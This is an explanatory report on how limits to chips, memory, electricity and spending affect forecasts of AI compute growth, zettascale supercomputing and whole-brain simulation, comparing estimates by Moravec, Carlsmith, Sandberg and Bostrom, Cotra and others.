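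Better software tuning has limited room to speed up AI. Developers already use finely tuned matrix code, and training typically achieves 20% to 70% of a chip's peak speed, so perfect software would make it only 1.4 to 5 times faster. Better algorithms could help more. Dally expects more efficient and more specialised AI models to reduce the computing needed for a task by a factor of 10 to 100. That would make existing machines more useful, but it would not raise their FLOP/s, the measure used in exascale and zettascale forecasts.

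In the abstract of *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, Leiserson and colleagues describe the gains to come as "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and subject to diminishing returns, rather than as a new Moore's law.

### Chips, memory and electricity

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies the bottlenecks for AI in 2025 as advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked DRAM chips placed next to the processor. The factories that print processors were not a bottleneck. Only three companies make most of the world's HBM. In December 2025 an executive at one of them, Micron, called the shortage the "most significant disconnect between demand and supply" of a 25-year career. Memory for phones, cars and game consoles also became more expensive.

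The shortage comes partly from specialisation. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, explains that once special circuits make processing take almost no time, programs have to wait for memory. The P100 can read about 0.37 × 10^12 16-bit numbers per second from memory, so it has to use each one in about 58 operations to stay busy. The B200 can read 16 × 10^12 4-bit numbers per second and has to use each one about 560 times. Programs that cannot reuse numbers that many times leave much of the chip idle.

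The supply of AI chips was still growing quickly in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters, to roughly 800,000. Because the newer chips are also faster, the computing power shipped per quarter doubled to two million H100-equivalents, ten times what Colossus had in March 2025. But almost all leading AI chips still depend on TSMC, which relies on a single supplier, ASML, for its most advanced lithography machines.

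Electricity is a harder limit, and Pilz and colleagues expected it to be the main one. The AI chips sold by about the start of 2026 would draw more than 10 gigawatts at full load. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a data centre needs roughly twice as much power as its chips, which brings the total to about 20 gigawatts. If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improves by 29%, the power required nearly doubles every year. Within five years it would reach about 500 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity consumption of the United States.

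Local politics could also slow construction. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) cites a Gallup survey from March 2026 in which 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. So far the effect looks small. The map shows 76 large sites in operation, 20 under construction and 8 projects that opponents or courts have contested, blocked or stopped. Companies can also spread a training run over several sites, which avoids the need for one very large power connection but doesn't reduce the total power needed.

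Spending and specialised chips achieve much less without leading-edge transistors, as China's experience shows. The country has plenty of electricity, money and specialised AI chips, but American export controls keep it from buying the best chips and the equipment to make them. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to examine one of China's largest AI sites. It has up to 286 megawatts for AI equipment, a quarter to a third as much as Colossus 2, but only about 7% of the computing capacity. If the site uses all of that power, it gets about a quarter as much computing from each megawatt as Colossus 2 does. Transistors are only part of the reason, because Huawei also has trouble getting good memory and its designs are less mature.

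### How long spending can grow

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) forecast that the money for ever-larger AI experiments would run out. It started from OpenAI's finding that the computation used in the largest experiments was doubling every 3.5 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Computing was becoming ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment had to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years to sustain the trend.

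The largest experiment at the time, the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, cost about $10 million. Carey assumed that a company would spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and that the US government would spend at most $200 billion, or 1% of GDP. Companies would then have to abandon the trend after 3.5 to 4.5 years, around 2022, and the government after five or six. If special hardware made computing a thousand times cheaper than expected, the trend could last three or four years longer.

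The trend ended well before 2028, the latest date Carey allowed. Training AlphaGo Zero took about 1.6 × 10^23 operations by Carey's figure. The largest known training run, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026, took about 9.4 × 10^26, according to Our World in Data, or nearly 6,000 times as many. At the old pace, that increase would have taken less than four years, but it took more than eight.

But growth slowed long before spending reached Carey's limit of $20 billion. If the chips that trained GPT-6 Astra ran at 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak and cost $2 an hour each, the run cost about $1.3 billion. This does not contradict Carey's forecast, which presented the limits as upper bounds, but it shows that a ceiling on spending is little help in predicting when growth will slow.

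Total spending on computing has gone far beyond what seemed plausible in 2018. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, and that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share.

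If AI investment grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, like the cost of the leading machines, it would rise from 1.4% to 10% of US GDP in about three years, making AI one of the largest parts of the economy. That would be possible only if AI earned enough to pay for it, or if investors were sure it soon would. Since the electricity used per dollar of chips has stayed roughly constant, power demand would rise just as fast.

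When budgets stop growing, the largest machines will improve only as fast as performance per dollar does. At 32% a year, a thousandfold improvement takes 25 years, compared with 7.5 years at the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year. Progress would slow severely, but it would not stall unless performance per dollar also stopped rising.

Rising transistor costs alone are unlikely to cause that soon. At Bajarin's estimate of $5.40 per billion transistors, the 80 billion in an H100 cost about $430 to make, or a little over 1% of the chip's price. The rest pays for memory, packaging, development and Nvidia's profit. Transistor costs could double without much effect on what buyers pay. Stronger competition could lower prices a lot, although that too would be a one-time gain.

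## How much computing a human brain needs

Estimates of the computing needed to match or simulate a human brain differ by tens of orders of magnitude, mainly because these are different tasks. A computer can match the brain's performance by any method, but a simulation has to reproduce the brain's parts, and the computing it needs depends on how small those parts are. Existing machines are probably fast enough to match the brain's performance. They are also fast enough to simulate a brain using some simple models of neurons (nerve cells), but not detailed ones.

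### Matching what a brain does

By the 1990s, robot vision programs could do roughly what the retina does, which is to detect edges and motion. The roboticist Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used them to estimate the needs of the whole brain:

1. The retina sends its results along about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre reports on one patch of the image, about ten times a second.
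2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions per result, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 10^14 instructions per second.

For memory, Moravec assumed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons), or 100 terabytes.

The third step is the weakest because it scales by volume. Moravec estimated that the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count would give only 10^12 instructions per second. He also compared his estimate with Deep Blue, the computer that beat chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a machine with a thirtieth of the brain's estimated power. The two figures agree if Kasparov's brain is only a thirtieth as efficient at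 chess as a dedicated chip, but Moravec had no separate evidence for that fraction.

Moravec predicted that machines costing about $1,000 would reach this level in the 2020s. He was nearly right about arithmetic. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card performs about 10^14 32-bit operations per second, although it costs more than $1,000 and an operation is not quite the same as an instruction. But the card has only 32 gigabytes of memory, about 1/3,000 of what Moravec thought a brain needs. He had assumed that computers would keep roughly one megabyte of memory for every million instructions per second, as they had throughout their history. The RTX 5090 has about 0.0003 megabytes for every million operations per second.

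The philosopher Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

- The mechanistic method estimates the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance.
- The functional method takes a part of the brain that software can already imitate and scales up, as Moravec did.
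- The limit method derives an upper bound from the brain's energy use and Landauer's principle, the minimum energy for erasing a bit.
- The communication method uses the amount of information that travels between parts of the brain. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly.

He relied most on the mechanistic method, which gave him a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He gave less weight to the functional method, partly because nobody is sure how much of the retina's or visual cortex's work the software reproduces.

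The limit method starts from the energy released by erasing a bit, which is at least 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature (about 310 kelvin). A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. The method assumes that a computer needs no more than one operation for each bit the brain erases, in which case 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough. Carlsmith does not consider the method airtight.

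Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, and that there is an under 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He warned that his choice of experts probably favoured low estimates. For all his figures, he also assumes the right software and enough memory to keep the processors busy. Creating that software may take far more computing than running it. One image-recognition network he cites needs about 10^10 operations to classify a picture, but training it took about 10^19.

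### Simulating the brain's parts

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, argue that emulating a brain requires a list of its parts, their connections and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but not an understanding of how the brain produces thought.

Nobody knows how small those parts have to be, so they defined eleven levels of detail. For most of them they estimated the computing by multiplying the number of parts, the operations per part and the time steps per second. Two of these levels matter most:

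- In a spiking network, each neuron is a single point that adds up its inputs and sends out a short electrical pulse, or spike, when the total is high enough. With 10^15 connections, 10 operations each and 1,000 steps per second, the product is 10^19 FLOP/s. (Sandberg and Bostrom print 10^18, which does not match their own factors.)
- In an electrophysiological model, each neuron consists of many short compartments with their own voltages. With 10^15 compartments, 1,000 operations each and 10,000 steps per second, the product is 10^22 FLOP/s.

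The finer levels track chemicals, then proteins, then single molecules, and the requirement rises to 10^43 FLOP/s.

Two later estimates are close to the figures for spiking networks. Simon told Bashor that his estimate of 1 to 10 exaflop/s and 4 petabytes came from "a straightforward extrapolation". Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), gives about 10 exaflop/s and 1 to 3 petabytes, even for very simple neurons. Elsewhere, however, Schons estimates that simulating a simple neuron takes one to ten million operations per second, which comes to only 0.09 to 0.86 exaflop/s for 86 billion neurons.

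### An estimate by hand

A spiking network does most of its work when a spike reaches a synapse, so a rough estimate is

FLOP/s = synapses × average firing rate × operations per synaptic event

The brain has about 10^14 synapses. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, write that neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fire up to about ten times a second. With ten operations per event, as in Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking network, the result is

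10^14 × 10 × 10 = 10^16 FLOP/s

This figure falls within Carlsmith's range. It is a thousandth of Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^19 for a spiking network because they assumed ten times as many synapses and updated each one 1,000 times a second rather than ten, whether or not a spike had arrived.

The program must also update the neurons. At 1,000 steps per second and ten operations per neuron per step, 86 billion neurons add about 9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 9% of the synapse total. Using 0.1-millisecond steps would raise this to 9 × 10^15 FLOP/s, nearly as much as the synapses need. All three factors in the formula are uncertain. If the average firing rate were one spike per second and each event took one operation, the synapses would need only 10^14 FLOP/s.

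### Which thresholds machines have passed

The last column compares each estimate with LineShine, which reaches 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s on Linpack and has about 13 petabytes of memory. "Low precision only" means that LineShine is too slow but Colossus 2, with a peak of about 3 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second, is fast enough.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Memory (petabytes) | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching performance** | | | |
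| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 (instructions) | 0.1 | Yes |
| Carlsmith, plausible range | 10^13–10^17 | Not estimated | Yes |
| Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 10^21 | Not estimated | Low precision only |
| **Simulating parts** | | | |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, groups of neurons | 10^15 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Hand estimate, spiking network | 10^16 | 0.8 (at 8 bytes per synapse) | Yes |
| Simon, 2013 | 10^18–10^19 | 4 | Lower end |
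| Schons, simple neurons | 10^19 | 1–3 | Low precision only |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | 10^18, or 10^19 by their factors | 8 | 10^18 yes, 10^19 low precision only |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrophysiology | 10^22 | 10 | Memory only |
| Chemicals in each compartment | 10^25 | 1,000 | No |
| Proteins | 10^26 | 10,000 | No |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 100,000 | No |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10^30 | 1,000,000 | No |
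| Single molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^11 | No |

"Low precision only" is weak evidence that a machine could run a brain simulation, because AI chips reach their peak speeds on dense matrix arithmetic. In a spiking network, only a few synapses are active at any moment, and they are scattered across memory.

A slowdown in computing matters most for simulating the brain at the electrophysiological level. LineShine is about 4,500 times too slow for this, but steady growth could close the gap in decades. Simulating the chemical level would take another thousandfold increase in speed, and simulating single molecules is out of reach at any plausible rate of growth.

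### What researchers have simulated

Researchers usually report a brain simulation's slowdown, the seconds of computing needed for one second of brain activity. The slowdown depends on how often the neurons fire, because each spike requires computation. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes a simulation of a cat-sized cortex, with 1.6 billion neurons on 147,456 processors. Its slowdown was 643 times the average firing rate in spikes per second, so at eight spikes per second it would be about 5,000.

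In 2013 the Japanese research institute RIKEN announced a larger simulation on the K computer, with about 2% of the human brain's neurons and a tenth of its synapses. The computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | K computer | 2,400 |
| Human brain, Fudan University, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 120 |
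| Macaque visual cortex, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 GPUs | 15 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | About 9 million, detailed | 26 billion | Fugaku | 32 |
| Human brain, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LineShine | Not reported |

Fudan's simulation was the first of these to include as many neurons as a human brain. According to Schons, it covered about five minutes of brain activity, which takes ten hours at that slowdown. The average neuron had about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. Golosio and colleagues add that the program did not store information about individual synapses.

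The mouse simulation is much smaller but more detailed. Its neurons have branches made of many compartments and are spread across 86 connected brain regions, according to Dueweke (2025), writing for the Allen Institute, one of the organisations behind the simulation. The 32-fold slowdown is less certain than the other figures because it comes from a blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

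This run gives a rough check on the electrophysiological estimate. It sustained about 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so running in real time would have taken 32 times as much, or 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. A human brain has about 9,500 times as many neurons as the model, so simulating one in real time with the same amount of computing per neuron would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, a fifth of Sandberg and Bostrom's figure. Human neurons are larger than those of mice and would need more compartments, which would narrow the difference.

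LineShine has run the largest simulation so far. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used 18,432 of the machine's 22,680 nodes and sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. That is more than twice the hand estimate for real time, but the simulation may not have run in real time, because they report about 2,900 seconds of computing without saying how much brain activity that covered.

A group led from Jülich is preparing a similar run on JUPITER, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the scale of the human cortex. The largest network Golosio and colleagues simulated had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs of another machine. For larger networks, they had four processes each build their own share of the network and measured how much memory each used. These measurements show that the planned network should fit in memory, but not how fast it would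 run. Futurism overstated this evidence when it reported that the team had demonstrated that a network of this size could run on JUPITER.

Models that follow anatomical measurements more closely tend to be far smaller. EBRAINS describes a model of a human cortical hemisphere with 3.5 million neurons and 42 billion synapses.

### Why memory and communication set the limit

The LineShine simulation used about 1.1% of its nodes' peak arithmetic speed, and the mouse simulation's speed was about 1.7% of Fugaku's Linpack score. Most of the arithmetic capacity of both machines therefore went unused, so faster arithmetic alone would have helped little.

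One reason is that a processor simulating a spiking network spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. When a spike arrives, the processor has to find the synapses it affects, read their strengths and update the receiving neurons. This takes only a few operations, but the neurons are scattered across memory in a pattern that the processor cannot easily predict.

Memory capacity is also a problem. Carlsmith recounts that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synapses of his brain model, so his program had to regenerate the model's anatomy at every time step. Feng and colleagues developed a similar method, in which the program draws each neuron's connections from a random-number generator and restarts the generator from the same seed to reproduce them whenever the neuron fires. In a test on a small part of the brain, this method and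 a more compact index together cut memory use to 22% of the original.

The method works only if synapses are random and never change. A brain that learns alters its synapses individually, so a simulation of learning would have to store them. At Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of eight bytes per synapse, 10^14 synapses would take 0.8 petabytes, which would fit in LineShine's 1.5 petabytes of fast memory. Their higher count of 10^15 synapses would take 8 petabytes, and most of that would have to go into slower memory.

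Progress in memory has also been uneven. By Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, the amount of working memory a dollar buys grew tenfold every 4.8 years, while access times took almost 19 years to improve tenfold. At those rates, the same money would buy nearly 10,000 times as much memory after 19 years, but the memory would respond only ten times faster. They suggested spreading a simulated brain over many processors, each with its own memory.

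That solution creates more communication. A neuron's targets may be on thousands of different processors, and every spike has to reach them on time. In the LineShine simulation, each process had to send messages of only 357 bytes to about 19,000 others on average. Network links typically need packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes to approach full speed, so messages this small would use about 4% of the bandwidth.

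Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by bundling messages going the same way. They also took advantage of the time real spikes take to travel, letting a spike due many steps later cross the network while the processors did other work. These methods made the program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it was with standard communication software.

Adding processors helps less and less, because each one has less arithmetic to do while its messages travel. When Feng and colleagues doubled the number of nodes simulating half a brain from 9,216 to 18,432, the program ran only about 1.5 times faster. According to Schons, communication was also the main cause of the slowdown in the Fudan run. Steve Furber, who designed the neuromorphic machine SpiNNaker around this problem, told Scientific American that the connections in conventional supercomputers are "much less well suited to real-time brain modeling".

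Extrapolating the trend in FLOP/s to a brain-scale target therefore makes real-time simulation look closer than it is. Carlsmith's estimates for matching the brain's performance have a similar weakness, because he assumes that memory and communication never slow the processors. But a program that only has to match performance need not copy the brain's wiring, so its designers can choose methods that suit the hardware.

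### What nobody has measured

A simulation can have as many neurons and synapses as a brain without reproducing how that brain is wired or how it learns. Feng and colleagues took the wiring for their model from magnetic resonance imaging, which divides the brain into small blocks. Each block of cortex in the model holds about 870,000 neurons. The scans indicate how strongly blocks connect to each other, but not which neurons connect, so the program assigns those connections at random. The model also leaves out learning, because biologists do not know enough about how synapses change across the whole brain.

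Checking the result is just as difficult. Feng and colleagues show the firing of 5,638 neurons in a healthy version of the model and one with epilepsy, and find steadier activity in the healthy one. That is a reasonable first test, but it covers less than one ten-millionth of the neurons. They also acknowledge an "apparent mismatch" between the output of spiking simulations and the signals that brain scanners record.

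The best evidence that computing is not the only obstacle is the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Biologists published a map of its connections in 1986, and a chip from that decade could run about 2,000 simple neurons. Yet Schons writes that there is still no great computational model of the worm. The map shows which neurons connect but not how each one responds to its inputs. To learn that, researchers need recordings of neural activity, and the best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons for a few minutes, in worms that cannot move.

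The worm may be an unusually hard case, because it twists too much for software to track its neurons while it crawls. Work on the fruit fly has been more encouraging. In 2024 a group at Berkeley used a complete wiring diagram of about 140,000 neurons to reproduce how a fly's brain responds to sugar, and the predictions matched real flies reasonably well. But most of the model's neurons did not fire, and it did not simulate flight, learning or courtship.

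Far more data are missing for the human brain. Optical microscopes can record about a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements per second. Schons estimates that recording every neuron in a human brain would take 17.2 trillion measurements per second, 860,000 times as many. He puts the cost of a first complete human wiring diagram at about $100 billion, even if software takes over the checking that people now do by hand.

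Another approach is to train a model on recordings of brain activity without first mapping every connection. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes one such project, in which scientists plan to collect data for five years. It is still unclear whether the project is feasible and how useful the resulting model would be. Faster computers could shorten the training but not the data collection.

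## How a slowdown moves the forecast dates

A temporary stall delays a forecast date by at most the length of the stall, but permanently slower growth can delay it by decades. The delay also depends on how much the forecast relies on hardware. Zettascale computing depends almost entirely on hardware, while brain emulation also needs scanning and neuroscience, and AI also needs money and better algorithms.

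### Zettascale at three growth rates

Zettascale is 455 times LineShine's Linpack score of 2.198 exaflop/s. The number of years from June 2026 to zettascale is therefore ln(455), or 6.12, divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

| | 1.87× a year | 1.4× a year | 1.19× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for the rate | TOP500 before it slowed | TOP500 after 2013 | Fastest machine since 2022 |
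| Zettascale | 2036 | 2044 | 2061 |
| Zettascale after a ten-year stall | 2046 | 2054 | 2071 |
| Brain simulation, electrophysiology (10^22 FLOP/s) | 2039 | 2051 | 2074 |
| Brain simulation, chemicals (10^25 FLOP/s) | 2050 | 2072 | 2114 |
| Delay for each extra factor of ten | 3.7 years | 6.8 years | 13.2 years |

A ten-year stall delays the dates in every column by ten years if growth then resumes at the old rate. A lasting slowdown can delay them longer. If the record stood still until 2036 and then grew 1.4-fold a year, zettascale would arrive in 2054, seven years earlier than with steady 1.19-fold annual growth and no stall.

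There is very little evidence for the slowest rate, which comes from just two machines. Frontier entered the list in June 2022 at 1.1 exaflop/s, and LineShine doubled that four years later. If a 5-exaflop/s machine entered the list in June 2028, average growth since 2022 would rise to 1.29 times a year, and the same extrapolation would give 2049 instead of 2061.

Slow growth also makes the forecast date more sensitive to mistakes about how much computing power a brain simulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for simulating the chemicals in each part of a neuron is a thousand times their estimate for electrophysiology. At the fastest growth rate, that difference delays the forecast date by 11 years, so a forecaster who picks the wrong level of detail is still roughly right. At the slowest rate, it delays the date by 40 years. These dates account only for arithmetic speed. Memory and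 communication also limit a real-time simulation, so it would probably come later.

### The 2018 forecast of zettascale by 2035

Ten researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology forecast in 2018 that the first zettascale machine would start work in 2035. Feldman (2018), in *Supercomputing Is Heading Toward an Existential Crisis*, reports that they extrapolated from the speed of the fastest machine on the TOP500 over time. Their forecast was for theoretical peak speed, which is easier to reach than the same score on Linpack. LineShine's peak is 2.736 exaflop/s, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts No. 1* (2026), so using peak speed makes the dates in the table only 4 to 15 months earlier.

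The fastest machine of 2018, Summit, had a peak of about 200 petaflop/s. To reach zettascale 17 years later, peak speed would have to grow 1.65-fold every year, which would have given about 11 exaflop/s by mid-2026. LineShine's peak is a quarter of that. Meeting the forecast by the end of 2035 would now take 1.86-fold growth every year, about the rate the TOP500 last sustained more than a decade ago, so zettascale will probably arrive years later than forecast.

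The researchers also wanted the machine to draw no more than 100 megawatts, which requires an efficiency of 10 teraflop/s per watt. The most efficient system of June 2026 achieves 73 gigaflop/s per watt, so efficiency has to rise 137-fold. The leading machines improved by an average of 32% a year from Titan to El Capitan, and at that rate the target would be reached in 2044. An owner willing to supply a gigawatt, as some AI companies already do, could have a zettascale machine in about 2036 at the same rate of improvement.

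Silicon may never become much more efficient than the 100-megawatt target requires. A zettascale machine that meets the target must deliver 10 teraflop/s per watt. Epoch AI's central estimate of the limit for CMOS is about 18 teraflop/s per watt, when converted to 64-bit arithmetic on the assumption that energy grows with the square of the number of bits. If the true limit is five times lower, which is within the estimate's error, a silicon zettascale machine will always need at least 270 megawatts.

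The Chinese researchers expected CMOS to reach its limit after 2025. They predicted that optical, quantum and biological processors would then start to replace it, first as accelerators alongside ordinary chips. This forecast was too early, since silicon is still improving and none of these technologies handles a noticeable share of supercomputing.

Feldman doubted that 64-bit zettascale would still be a meaningful target in 2035. Only traditional simulation relies on 64-bit arithmetic, and he thought machine learning might dominate supercomputing by then, making other measures of performance more important. That shift is happening faster than he suggested. Colossus 2 already exceeds 10^21 operations per second at 8 bits, and its owner has no reason to care about its 64-bit speed. Zettascale at 64 bits could arrive very late simply because few buyers want it.

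### Sandberg's model of brain emulation

Extending a single line gives a single date, however uncertain its inputs are. A Monte Carlo model instead runs the calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs and reports the spread of results. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, used this method to estimate when somebody could first emulate a human brain. Each run has seven steps:

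1. Choose the level of detail that an emulation needs. The average is around detailed electrophysiology, with a typical spread of one level in either direction. The level determines the computing power required.
2. Choose a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each factor of ten equally likely.
3. Take historical data on computing power per dollar, draw a random sample from them, and fit an S-curve to the sample.
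4. Find the year in which the budget first buys enough computing power. In some runs, the curve levels off too low and that year never comes.
5. Choose a year within the next 30 in which serious research on scanning begins, and add the time until a scan succeeds, typically about ten years.
6. Starting from the same year, add the time neuroscientists need to learn how to turn a scan into a working model. This has a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
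7. Take the latest of the three dates, for hardware, scanning and neuroscience.

Emulation arrives only when scanning, neuroscience and hardware are all ready, so a hardware stall delays it only if hardware ends up being the last of the three. Suppose that in one run scanning is ready in 2042 and neuroscience in 2055. If hardware would have arrived in 2060, a ten-year stall delays emulation to 2070. If hardware would have arrived in 2040, the same stall delays hardware to 2050, and emulation still arrives in 2055, when neuroscience is ready.

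Sandberg ran the model 100,000 times with data published in 2006, then did the same with a dataset from 2001. He also tried a plain exponential, which never levels off.

| Version | Runs that never get enough hardware | Median date in the other runs | Middle half of those dates | Usual last obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, 2006 data | 20% | 2064 | 2053–2080 | Hardware (56%) |
| S-curve, 2001 data | 51% | 2059 | 2047–2074 | Neuroscience (51%) |
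| Exponential | None | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Hardware |

The medians are misleading on their own because they leave out the runs in which emulation never happens. The older data give a median of 2059, but only 49% of those runs ever succeed, so the chance of emulation by 2059 is about 25%. With the newer data, the chance of emulation by 2059 is higher, at roughly 31%, even though the median is five years later. A low ceiling on computing power makes the median earlier by removing many runs that would otherwise have succeeded late.

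The exponential gives a later date than the S-curve, even though it never flattens, because the two curves fit the past differently. An exponential has one growth rate, so it averages the slow early decades with the faster recent ones. An S-curve can be steep in the middle, so it follows the recent speed-up and continues it for some decades before flattening. AI Impacts describes similar data in which computing power per dollar grew tenfold about every five years from 1940 to 2014, but every four years after 2000. Growth by fifteen factors of ten would take 75 years at the slower rate and 60 at the faster. Every exponential run also reaches the target eventually, so even the late ones count towards the median, while S-curve runs that flatten before reaching it are left out.

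A ten-year hardware stall would delay the exponential version's date by about ten years, to around 2125, because hardware is nearly always the last requirement to be met. The main version's date would move by less than ten years, because scanning or neuroscience comes last in over two-fifths of its runs. The date in the version with the older data would move least. If the stall also lowered the final ceiling, a larger share of runs would never succeed.

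The model leaves out the cost of electricity. Sandberg calculates that most emulations would use far more energy than a real brain, and some more than the world's electricity supply at the time. He therefore thinks energy could hold back the earlier emulations, particularly where hardware is the last obstacle. But he also requires an emulation to run in real time. A project that accepted a tenth of that speed would need a tenth of the hardware and could start years sooner.

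There may also be an error in the units. Sandberg says that simulating the brain's proteins would take 10^27 MIPS (million instructions per second), or 10^33 instructions per second. In 2008, he and Bostrom had estimated 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP/s for that level. If the model itself uses FLOP/s figures as MIPS, it requires a million times too much computing. Correcting that would make the hardware dates 24 to 30 years earlier at the growth rates AI Impacts gives, and neuroscience would then determine most of the outcomes.

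Sandberg warns readers to take the results "with a great deal of salt", because they mostly combine his own guesses. He doesn't regard the 20% as a serious estimate of the chance that emulation is impossible. The model also leaves out the possibility that brains cannot be emulated, to which he could not assign a probability. The model is most useful for showing which assumptions matter. The shape of the hardware curve matters more than almost any other assumption, moving the median date by half a century.

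### Whether computing costs have a permanent floor

The economist Robin Hanson praised an early version of the model but thought its S-curve was very implausible. In that version, the cost of computing approached a floor by about 2040 and never fell again. Hanson accepted that physics sets limits and that costs might fall more slowly, but he argued that a permanent floor would mean growing a brain in a womb stays cheaper than building an equivalent machine for ages, even though brains seem far from the best possible design. He added that setting a fixed maximum budget means assuming that the economy stops growing.

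In the later version of his paper, Sandberg concedes that a physical limit need not set a minimum price, since a rich enough civilisation could afford enormous amounts of hardware. He also includes the exponential curve, which has no lower limit, and reports the share of runs that never succeed, a number that Hanson had missed. For the older data, that share is more than half.

Hanson is right about the very long run. Even if computing never became cheaper, budgets growing 3% a year would buy ten times as much after 78 years, so "never" should usually be "much later". But this growth would help little this century, because a project that needs a thousand times more computing than its budget can buy would have to wait more than 230 years.

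A floor is also more plausible for silicon than for computing in general. At Epoch AI's central estimate of the CMOS limit, an electrophysiological simulation of the brain running at 10^22 16-bit operations per second would take about 34 megawatts, roughly what today's largest supercomputers draw. The limit would therefore not rule out such a simulation. But 34 megawatts is still 1.7 million times the 20 watts of a real brain, and simulating the brain's chemicals would take 34 gigawatts. Hanson's cheap emulations would require either a much better substrate than silicon or a much simpler description of the brain.

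### Dating AI by the price of computing

Some forecasters have used the same arithmetic for AI. They estimate how much computing human-level AI would need and work out when somebody could afford it.

*Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017) assumes that matching the brain takes 10^16 to 10^22 FLOP/s, which would have cost between $1,000 and $1 billion an hour in 2015, and that organisations would pay $100,000 to $1 million an hour. In the worst case, the price has to fall by a factor of 10,000. If each tenfold drop takes 12 years, that happens in 2063. With middle values, the hardware was already affordable in 2017, although the post expected training to take longer.

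The price has fallen faster than the post's worst case. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and performs 10^15 16-bit operations per second, 10^22 operations per second now costs about $20 million an hour, a fiftieth of the 2015 figure. Even if each further tenfold drop from that price takes 12 years, the forecast date would be 2054. A ten-year stall would delay that to 2064, but it would not change the middle estimate, because prices passed it years ago.

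Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is much more elaborate. It forecasts "transformative AI", which *Forecasting Transformative AI* defines as AI powerful enough to create a qualitatively different future. Cotra estimated the computing needed to train such a system, rather than to run it. The report uses several comparisons with biology, or anchors, ranging from the computing a brain does in one lifetime to all the computing that animal nervous systems did during evolution. Its estimates of the requirement therefore span more than 20 orders of magnitude.

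Cotra then multiplied operations per dollar, dollars spent, and the gain from better algorithms to estimate how much computing a developer could use in each year. *Biological Anchors* puts the resulting chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Moore's law in the strict sense has only a small part in this. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that Cotra expected operations per dollar to double every 2.5 years at first and to level off after a millionfold gain by 2100. Over the first 20 years or so, she thought a 144-fold gain could come from five sources:

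| Source | Gain |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3× |
| Chips designed for deep learning | 6× |
| Research costs spread over more years of sales | 2× |
| Hardware that buyers keep for longer | 2× |
| Mass production and specialisation | 2× |

Slower progress itself provides some of these gains, so, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*, hardware will first get better and then cheaper. If transistors had stopped improving in 2020, the other four sources would still have made computing 48 times cheaper, an improvement of 21% a year instead of 28%. However, each of the three twofold gains can happen only once.

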